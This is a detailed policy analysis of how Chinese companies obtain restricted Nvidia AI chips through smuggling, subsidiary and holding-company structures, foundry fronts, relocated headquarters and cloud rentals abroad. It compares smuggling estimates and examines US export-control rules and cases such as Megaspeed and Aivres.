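These shares leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, includes them and puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Its figure for smuggled chips, 452,000, is 16% of that total, or 25% if rented chips are excluded. A companion article in ChinaTalk also reached 2.8 million by working back from the compute that Chinese models need for training and use. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the companion article estimates that China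 needs at least about 558,000 H100-equivalents and then assumes that it uses only 20% of its capacity. If it used 40%, the estimate would fall to 1.4 million.

### How the estimates compare

*AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report by the AI policy think tank IAPS, judged that smuggling was happening "to a limited extent" and might grow. The first widely used estimate of its size came in June 2025, when CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

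Grunewald and his co-author Tim Fist simulated two ways of smuggling for that paper. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers and send some of them on to China. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, though CNAS calls this data "patchy and likely unreliable". Dealers can advertise chips they don't have or chips that another dealer is also advertising.

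The CNAS figure covers one year and Epoch's 660,000 covers all smuggling through 2025, so they can't be compared directly. CNAS also counts old and new chips equally. The table separates the years and converts the units, using Epoch's conversions for 2024 and 2025. Ranges are 90% ranges.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
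| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates differ more on which chips were smuggled into China than on how many. For 2024, Epoch assumes that 83% were H100s or H200s and CNAS assumes about 67%, with older A100s making up most of the rest. For 2025, Epoch assumes that about half were Blackwell chips, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. ChinaTalk also counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as a full H100 in its cumulative total of 452,000, which adds almost 40,000 H100-equivalents compared with Epoch's conversion.

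The three estimates agree partly because they share a method. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025, and Epoch based its model of the resale market on CNAS's work. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. The Super Micro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Grunewald's median forecast for 2026 is about a tenth of Epoch's median for 2025. He expected smugglers to bring in about 20,000 B300-equivalents, with a range of 2,000 to 100,000. A B300 has roughly 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so this is about 50,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 5,000 to 250,000.

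He expected China to get most of its new computing power that year legally, with licensed H200s supplying about 60% of some 320,000 B300-equivalents. That would have taken around 480,000 H200s. Grunewald estimated that by November 2026 only about 40,000 had entered mainland China since the United States allowed the sales. Chinese companies that can't get licensed chips have more reason to buy smuggled ones, so his forecast for smuggling may well be too low.

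### Checks from trade, construction and purchases

Customs statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on prosecutors or a detection rate. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce this gap because the shipper has to deceive Malaysian officials, while the importer has less to hide because selling the chips is legal in China.

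If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers, it would equal about 90,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether we use the price of Lui's H100 servers or Epoch's figures for Super Micro. That would be a large amount for one route, but national trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit that one country counts and the other doesn't. Some of the servers may also hold no controlled chips. Juniewicz also wrote Epoch's April estimate, but these trade records are separate evidence.

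Shipments to South-East Asia are a rougher check on smuggling estimates. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached about $1.9 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier. The increase could have causes other than smuggling, because Malaysia was building data centres and buyers had a reason to stock up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. Chinese customers could also rent chips in Malaysia without importing them.

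Comparing chip purchases with electricity supply is more informative for a single company. OBON, the Bangkok firm that reportedly bought the Super Micro servers, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run them, and all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts. Nvidia responded, in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America".

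Data centre construction in western China shows demand for restricted chips but not how many arrived, because operators can plan for chips they never get. Engadget, relaying Bloomberg, reports that operators there were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, about a quarter of the 466,000 in Epoch's median estimate. US officials now believe that China has smuggled at least 115,000 chips, according to Bloomberg's sources.

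Purchase records and physical finds prove that restricted chips are in China, but they document far too few to test a national estimate. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* notes that Chinese universities and research institutes were still acquiring them in late 2026, months after the period in which C4ADS counted 56. Lava, an Israeli security firm, detected 32 B300s on the network of the state-owned company China Telecom through monitoring software reachable from outside, but could not say where the chips physically were.

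In one case, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre to a sample it had sold to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had the required permits and a signed promise from the buyer not to divert the rack.

Seizures are small too. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that customs officers in Kuala Lumpur have linked one network to at least five cases and just over $25 million in seized goods. That is less than 1% of the gap in the trade data for 2024 and 2025. That share is a poor guide to Epoch's detection rate, which also counts smuggling that investigators discover after the chips have gone.

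### Higher claims and Nvidia's objection

In late 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that a network of companies had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China, which suggests more smuggling than Epoch's median estimate. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. That is about $31,000 a chip, a plausible price for the H100s and H200s that reportedly made up most of the shipments.

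It is unclear how much this overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. The chips in The Information's report were H100s, H200s and some A100s, while Epoch thinks the missing Megaspeed chips were mostly Blackwells, so the two probably don't overlap completely. If the report is right, this network alone moved almost as much computing power as all of Epoch's documented cases combined.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 1.5 million B200s, or 2.1 million H200s, by dividing by the rated power of the chip alone, but servers and cooling also need power. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers those too, it is up to 15 times the capacity needed for OBON's servers, or about 1.2 million chips and 2.1 million H100-equivalents on Epoch's figures.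 That is still above Epoch's upper limit, though SemiAnalysis's estimate is later and may include chips smuggled in 2026. SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count or explained how it separates smuggled chips from the rest, so outsiders can't check its estimate.

Nvidia says little smuggling takes place. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and called it tiny compared with China's domestic computing power. Nvidia did not say what total the percentage refers to. If it means the "tens of millions" of Nvidia chips in approved countries, half a percent of 20 million would be 100,000, which is not far from the 157,000 on Epoch's list. The figure also covers only court cases, so it leaves out the undetected smuggling that makes up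 most of Epoch's estimate.

The comparison with China's own chips is harder to defend. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is almost three quarters of that, and the 282,000 in documented cases would be close to a third. The documented share drops to about 7% if we leave out Megaspeed and count only the Super Micro servers that prosecutors specifically trace to China.

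## Subsidiaries, holding companies and hidden buyers

Smugglers lie about where a server is going, but a Chinese company can also get access to controlled chips that are delivered to the stated address, if the company ordering them appears to belong to someone else. Some of these arrangements break US law. Others were lawful when the companies made them, because the rules applied to a different part of the transaction.

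Nvidia's reported sales to Chinese customers depend heavily on how it locates its customers. In November 2025 the company began sorting revenue by where customers have their headquarters instead of by their billing addresses. Reclassifying the same sales this way added $7.9 billion to its 2024 billings to Chinese customers, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*.

### Four tests on one chain

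A hypothetical AI developer headquartered in Shenzhen owns a holding company in Singapore, which owns an operating company in Malaysia. The Malaysian company orders Nvidia servers for a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore. There are four ways to decide whether the order needs a licence.

The place of delivery is the simplest factor. The servers are going to Malaysia, and shipping them there did not require a licence until the November 2026 rule took effect. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (The National Law Review, 2026). BIS reviews these applications case by case.

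Checking where the buyer is headquartered would not identify the developer here, because the buyer is the Malaysian company, which runs its business from Kuala Lumpur. The check would identify the developer only if the developer ordered in its own name.

The ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, so the order needs a licence wherever the servers are going. Extra holding companies make no difference as long as the exporter can trace them. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company in the Alibaba group, is a real example. The Business Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* follows its ownership through one Cayman Islands company to another, Alibaba Group Holding. The test depends on where the top company has its headquarters, which for Alibaba is Hangzhou, rather than on its Cayman registration.

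This test does affect Chinese companies that buy openly through subsidiaries. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned every application without action.

The fourth test, ownership or control, applies mainly when an owner is on the Entity List. The table assumes that the developer is on the list and that BIS's 50% ownership rule, currently suspended, is in force. It shows what happens to the Malaysian order if the developer sells the Singapore company outright, or sells 60% of it to a Singaporean investor and keeps 40%.

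| Test | Original chain | Developer sells everything | Developer keeps 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of delivery | Licence since 19 November 2026 | Licence | Licence |
| Headquarters of the buyer | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Licence | No licence | Probably no licence |
| 50% ownership by listed companies | Licence | No licence | No licence, unless other listed companies own at least 10% |

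A spin-off therefore defeats both ownership tests, even if the new owner is a friend of the old one and the developer remains the only customer. Only the delivery test still works, and only for data centres in the five countries. If the data centre were in Japan, the order would pass all four tests after the sale.

Under the delivery test, buyers in the five countries need no licence if they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sale and the parties' ultimate parents to BIS every month. As The National Law Review words this exemption, a Californian company with a Chinese parent could qualify, though it would still need a licence under the ultimate-parent test. IBTimes UK reports on one such company, RiCloud AI, a San Jose firm linked to a parent in Shenzhen, which Nvidia made a cloud partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated.

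### The Entity List and the 50% rule

The Entity List names more than 3,000 companies and organisations, and BIS usually refuses licences to supply them. The list traditionally applied only to those named on it, so a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company could keep buying as long as it was not buying for its parent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to change this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, often called the 50% rule. The rule, which BIS later suspended, automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any non-US company in which listed entities owned at least 50%, directly or indirectly, alone or together (BIS, 2025). For example, two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20% would together reach the threshold (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*).

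The rule applies to indirect ownership one step at a time. Suppose a listed company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of an operating company. The listed company's share of the operating company's profits is only 25%, but the rule covers both firms, because the holding company is restricted and owns half of the operating company. If the listed company instead owns 49% of the holding company, and the holding company owns all of the operating company, the rule covers neither, even though the listed company's share of the operating company's profits is now 49%.

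The rule also doesn't cover firms that a listed company controls but owns less than half of. A listed company might appoint most of a firm's board and own 49% of its shares without triggering the rule. BIS partly made up for this by requiring more of exporters. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that if an exporter knows a listed company owns part of a foreign buyer, but not how much, the exporter must find out or apply for a licence. If several listed companies own a buyer, the strictest restrictions on any of them apply, even if the most restricted owner has the smallest stake.

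The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The United States then suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce, and in exchange China suspended its export restrictions on rare earths, minerals that many industries need.

The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, but BIS published an extension of the suspension the day before, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) confirms. The suspension now runs through 10 January 2027, as does the extended truce. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the delay. The text of the rule is unchanged, so it will return automatically unless BIS acts again.

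The suspension matters less for AI chips than for most other goods, because a buyer with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a licence anyway. The rule would make the most difference where listed Chinese companies jointly own half of a firm whose ultimate parent is elsewhere. It would also spare BIS the slow work of finding and naming every new subsidiary. BIS added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, according to Reuters' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The report adds that the Trump administration had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

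### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud firm whose missing chips account for much of Epoch's list of diversion cases, ended this pause. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* traces its later changes of name and ownership through company records. In March 2023, Megaspeed took its present name and passed to Huang Le Limited. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was Megaspeed's managing director until November 2023, when Swiftdata, a newly founded Singapore company, became its sole owner.

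The Straits Times does not name Swiftdata's shareholders. Swiftdata and Megaspeed have the same sole director, whom the newspaper could not find. An interior design firm occupies Swiftdata's registered address. An exporter that checked no further than Swiftdata would have concluded that the buyer and its parent were both Singaporean. Megaspeed could then buy Nvidia's best chips for data centres in Malaysia without a licence.

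Megaspeed relied on outside funding to grow. Its assets rose from $33 million to almost $3 billion during 2024, and its liabilities also reached almost $3 billion. Apex, the Alibaba company in Singapore, provided some of the money by lending to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in 2024. Reuters reports that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as security, while The Business Times describes a narrower pledge of specified equipment, intellectual property and related rights. The arrangement was still active on 11 November 2026.

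In December 2026 Reuters reported on internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth a total of $13.3 billion. The total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions as well as hardware orders, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so it does not measure how many chips Megaspeed bought. ChinaTalk puts Megaspeed's reported purchases of Nvidia chips at $7.5 billion or more. The Information gave the same sum for chips that a network of companies moved into China, and the two figures may come from the same source.

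Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* describes two of the largest entries involving Apex: a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system, close to the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. An Indonesian telecoms company reportedly paid about $100 million for 32 such racks, or $3.1 million each. If the 615 systems were also racks, the deposit was large enough to cover their full price, and Alibaba's subsidiary financed hardware that Megaspeed would own.

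That would explain why Alibaba used an intermediary. If Apex had ordered the racks itself, the ultimate-parent test would have required a licence. Apex instead amended an agreement for computing services, which the controls did not cover at the time. A lender or customer is not a parent, however much it pays, so none of the four tests would have treated Alibaba as the buyer.

The records do not show who used the computing power or whether any hardware reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. GZERO Media repeats an allegation that some of Megaspeed's servers ended up at a technology company in Shanghai. That would violate export controls, although lending money to a Malaysian company did not.

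US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, which had produced no public charges by early December 2026. House Democrats are separately investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case.

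Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but its police are investigating alleged "false declarations" about server purchases. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the chips never entered Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Singaporean and American officers questioned Alice Huang in 2025. Singapore let her go for lack of evidence but barred her from returning. US authorities suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China calls groundless.

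On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex and Speedmatrix, to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than showing that diversion happened. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted controlled chips and that it will challenge the listing.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips. BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made products, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. BIS rejected this reading, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS has the better argument for advanced chips, because the foreign direct product rule already gives it jurisdiction over them worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential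 loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that the listing also makes a licence much harder to get, since BIS applies a presumption of denial. Leaving out Footnote 4 may still matter for less powerful chips made abroad.

A more obvious gap is that the listing omits at least three of Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The company's accounts for 2024 show seven subsidiaries in five foreign countries, but the listed companies are all in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. The Affiliates Rule would cover any omitted subsidiary in which Megaspeed owns at least half. While BIS has the rule suspended, an exporter can deal with such a subsidiary unless it is buying for Megaspeed or the goods need a licence for another reason.

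### Aivres and Inspur

Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers, shows how a company can keep operating after BIS lists it. The Biden administration put Inspur Group on the Entity List in March 2023, saying the company had sought American technology for military supercomputers. The New York Times investigated what happened afterwards in an article that The Indian Express also published, as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*.

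Within days of the listing, Inspur registered its main business at a building down the road. Its subsidiary in Silicon Valley became Aivres, and other subsidiaries kept buying from American companies such as Intel because the listing covered only the parent. BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries two years later, as ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reported, but Aivres was not among them.

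From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to South-East Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. Its customers included Megaspeed and other companies that serve Alibaba and ByteDance.

The four tests have little effect here because Aivres is the seller. When Nvidia sells chips to a company in California for use in servers there, nothing leaves the country. When Aivres then ships the servers abroad, the tests apply to the companies that receive them, many of which have no Chinese parent on paper. Even the Affiliates Rule would not cover Aivres, because it is an American company. Its ownership might also fall below the rule's 50% threshold. Inspur owns only a third of Aivres's parent, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked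 how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*, although stakes held by other listed shareholders would count towards the 50%.

US law forbids anyone to buy restricted American products on behalf of a listed company, so the case against Aivres depends largely on whether it buys for itself or for Inspur. Jordan Nanos, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told the New York Times that Aivres has the same servers, employees and offices as Inspur's earlier American business. This is evidence of a close connection, but prosecutors would still need to link particular purchases to Inspur. Federal officials have begun looking into Aivres, but the newspaper could not establish how far they had got. Aivres did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

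The newspaper makes a more serious allegation about Maginfra, a Chinese company founded in 2025 down the street from Inspur's headquarters. In six months, Maginfra imported more than $700 million worth of servers from Malaysia, including more than 1,500 at prices typical of advanced AI servers. The Malaysian manufacturer that sent them also does business with several Inspur companies. The prices suggest a violation but don't prove one, because the trade records don't list which chips the servers contained.

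Maginfra has no direct formal link to Inspur, though the head of its parent company has worked for firms affiliated with Inspur, and many of its patents name inventors who used to work there. Both companies belong to Chinese government bodies. The 50% rule covers companies that a listed company owns, directly or through subsidiaries, so it would not automatically cover a sister company with the same government owner. In 2026 the Trump administration gave Maginfra a licence to buy H200s.

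### Having chips made through another designer

A Chinese company can also use another firm as a front to have its own chips made abroad. A foundry such as TSMC makes many copies of a customer's design on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A packaging company then assembles one or more dies, sometimes with memory, into a finished chip.

Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, has been on the Entity List since 2019, and US rules have kept it from ordering advanced chips from TSMC since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and then stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. CSIS reported that year, citing government officials,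 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of the dies. That is far more than the number of AI processors any smuggler has been accused of moving.

Sophgo did not hide that it was Chinese. A Chinese designer could legally order chips from TSMC if they were below the performance thresholds and not for a listed company, and TSMC depended on its customer for much of that information. A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published in January 2025 explains why foundries find this hard to check:

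- The existing warning sign was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but a chip with fewer transistors can still exceed the performance threshold.
- A customer can order dies that look harmless and have another company package them into a more powerful chip.
- Contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and the file does not always show how fast the chip will be.

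BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. Under the January 2025 rule, foundries and packaging companies must treat certain chips made with advanced processes as controlled AI chips, whatever the customer says, unless they can show otherwise. They can do so if BIS has approved the chip's designer or if the designer is "authorized". Under the original terms, an authorized designer had to be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no ultimate parent in a restricted country, and agree to supply information that the foundry passes to BIS. From April 2026, it also had to have applied for BIS approval.

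Some foundries and approved packaging companies could also certify the finished chip's characteristics themselves, such as its transistor count. This let them keep making chips for Chinese designers without a licence, which ChinaTalk calls a self-certification loophole. Their certification is better evidence than a designer's word, but the certifying company is also being paid to make the chip.

The November 2026 rule closed this route for designers from China and many other countries, including the five with the new delivery requirement. BIS looks at both the designer's location and its ultimate parent. Unless a designer from one of these countries is approved or authorized, the foundry now generally needs a licence wherever it sends the chips. A foundry would therefore have to stop an order like Sophgo's even if it knew of no connection to Huawei. A front company in Taiwan that hid its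 Chinese parent could still mislead BIS, though it would now have to get through an application.

The change also affects chips unrelated to AI data centres. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually, but notes that the agency now processes licences much more slowly.

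### Moving the headquarters

A company can also change the result of the ultimate-parent test by moving its real headquarters out of China. Many Chinese firms have opened offices in Singapore to reduce their exposure to US-China tensions, a practice known as "Singapore-washing" (Khaleej Times, *What is Megaspeed?*, 2026). Opening an office does not change the result if the parent's headquarters stays in China. If the headquarters does move, the company's subsidiaries no longer count as Chinese buyers under the chip controls, even if the founders and most of the engineers stay the same.

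The November 2026 rule makes Singapore a less useful destination. Advanced chips delivered there now need a licence, and chip designers based there face the same tighter foundry rules as designers in China. A relocated company could still order chips for a data centre in Japan without needing a licence.

China has its own reasons to object to such moves, since it can lose technology and control over a promising company. The AI start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of the company complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The review concerned a sale to an American company rather than access to Nvidia chips, but it showed that Beijing may still claim authority over a company's technology after its headquarters has left China.

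## Renting chips in foreign data centres

Until November 2026, US law mostly allowed Chinese developers to rent advanced chips in other countries. Nvidia chips could sit in Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the investor Stephen Wu puts it in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

### Training a model from another country

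Suppose a developer in Shenzhen rents a cluster, meaning a large group of linked chips, in Johor and trains a model on it.

1. The developer signs a contract with a cloud company, sometimes through an intermediary. The contract sets the number of chips, the price and the length of the lease. Money and paperwork cross the border.
2. The cloud company buys the servers, installs them in a data centre and reserves them for the developer. The chips cross a border into Malaysia, while the developer receives only login details.
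3. The developer sends its training data and its code to Johor, over a network or on drives.
4. Engineers in Shenzhen start the training run, watch its progress and restart it after faults. Commands travel to Johor, and measurements and error messages travel back.
5. The cluster saves the weights at intervals, and the developer downloads the final version. It can also leave the weights in Johor and run the model for customers from there.

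The file in the last step is small compared with the equipment that produced it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen in *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*. At 16 bits each, the parameters would take up about 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

In April 2026 ChinaTalk wrote that latency, the delay in sending signals over a distance, probably kept Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training. Its November article treats the same kind of cluster as well suited to such training, and that view seems more likely to be right. Chips constantly exchange results during a training run, but that traffic stays inside the data centre. The short delay between Shenzhen and Johor affects only the engineers' commands. The delay would matter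 much more if the developer split a single run between chips in China and Malaysia.

Developers usually rent a whole cluster to train a large model, because they need thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in South-East Asia for five to seven years.

Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has arranged to rent Nvidia chips in Japan. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, citing the Financial Times, describes a data centre near Osaka where Tencent is the only user. The chips belong to Datasection, a Japanese company that used to sell marketing services, and a Tokyo firm is the intermediary. Datasection can end the agreement if US rules change.

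Buying cloud time by the hour is more flexible than reserving a cluster. The customer shares a pool of chips with others and pays for what it uses. This suits experiments, small adjustments to an existing model, or running a finished one, but the customer can't count on getting thousands of linked chips at short notice. Data, code and results cross the border in both cases.

A customer who pays for a finished model's answers gets much less control than one who rents chips. The provider has already trained the model and keeps the weights, so only questions and answers cross the border. The customer can't use the provider's chips to train its own model. It can, however, collect the answers and train a model on them elsewhere, which is known as distillation.

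### Why renting was lawful

In January 2009, long before anyone rented clusters to train chatbots, BIS advised that selling computing capacity falls outside the EAR. It was answering questions about grid and cloud computing, and later considered the same principle for software that customers use online without downloading it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) explains that, in that case, only the customer could be an exporter of the data it stored and retrieved. The National Law Review points out that the provider could still come under the EAR if it sent the customer controlled software or technology.

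Training a model abroad fitted this advice well because the developer in Shenzhen bought only a service. The developer supplied its own data and code, and the weights it downloaded were its own work.

BIS became more cautious in May 2025, when it issued a policy statement about training AI models for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Mondaq, supplying chips or services to a data centre for such training became a red flag, a sign that the seller should investigate further, because the model might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A supplier who knew of such a use could be breaking the law, but training a model for a Chinese company was not in itself a violation. BIS also warned that a foreign company could be added to the Entity List for training a model that might support those uses.

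BIS had a stronger tool for some countries, because it could attach conditions to export licences. Mondaq notes that US licences to ship advanced chips to the Middle East usually forbid Chinese companies from using the chips, even remotely. BIS could not attach such a condition to most shipments to Malaysia, because they needed no licence.

The law was also less clear for data centres with one dominant Chinese customer. Tan called the rentals "perfectly legal" in May 2026, but WilmerHale reports that BIS said in its November rule that an older licence requirement already applied when an exporter supplied chips on behalf of a Chinese company. One of BIS's examples is a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, Datasection's data centre in Osaka might have needed a licence from the start, although Datasection says the US Commerce Department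 and Nvidia approved its use of the chips.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies know who their customers are, but they don't publish the share of their computing power that goes to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers, and none would say. It therefore based its April 2026 estimate of Chinese rentals abroad on reports of individual projects. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster in Johor that Oracle, an American cloud company, runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk gave each project a range, added ranges for data centres elsewhere and allowed for undiscovered rentals. A simulation then produced a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 1,026,000, more than a third of ChinaTalk's total for China.

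In November ChinaTalk estimated with a new model that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power. They provide about a third of the computing power that Chinese companies can use to train the most advanced AI models, because rented chips tend to be in bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk puts the rented amount at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents and calls its numbers "illustrative, not gospel".

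The share fell because the estimated total rose, not because the estimate of rented chips fell. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million, compared with 2.8 million in April. That would mean the estimate of chips China doesn't rent rose from about 1.8 million to 4.8 million in seven months. New purchases and production could hardly explain all of that increase, so much of it probably comes from the new model.

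*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from reported rentals to Chinese companies. The upper bound is the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, minus chips that cloud companies don't own, chips sold to China and chips reserved for leading American AI developers. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound, but that assumes journalists have found most of the large deals.

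Some of those deals are small by the standards of AI training. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan considers enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. ByteDance plans to use 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). That is about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or 7–8% of ChinaTalk's November estimate.

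### Johor

Johor's data centres grew partly because Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, when it decided that they used too much land, water and energy. Malaysia welcomed the industry and soon attracted Chinese investment, as The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025) describes. Building in Malaysia is also cheaper, at $7 million per megawatt compared with $12 million in Singapore, according to JPMorgan figures cited in Gupta's *Malaysia’s data centre pipeline beats neighbours, but Singapore will keep premium status*. Malaysia offers large tax allowances too, and a new site can get electricity in about three years.

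Epoch AI tracks large data centres worldwide, including several that appear to serve Chinese companies. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that, among the tracked data centres outside China with links to Chinese tenants, three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the computing power. Two of the three belong to DayOne, a Singapore-based developer. The larger of DayOne's two sites, at Nusajaya, has an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of ChinaTalk's total for rented chips.

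Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) bases that estimate on satellite and drone images, cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available at the time. This evidence can show roughly how much computing power a building can support but not who uses it, and Epoch lists the owner of the chips as unknown. The best clue to the user is that DayOne's accounts show 69% of its revenue coming from a technology company with a "leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance.

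The 94% figure probably exaggerates Johor's importance, because a small rental in an ordinary data centre is much harder to spot than a new campus. S&P Global, the credit-rating and research company, estimates that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of Johor's data-centre capacity, according to The Korea Times. The estimate measures capacity rather than chips, so some of that capacity may serve online shopping or video instead of AI.

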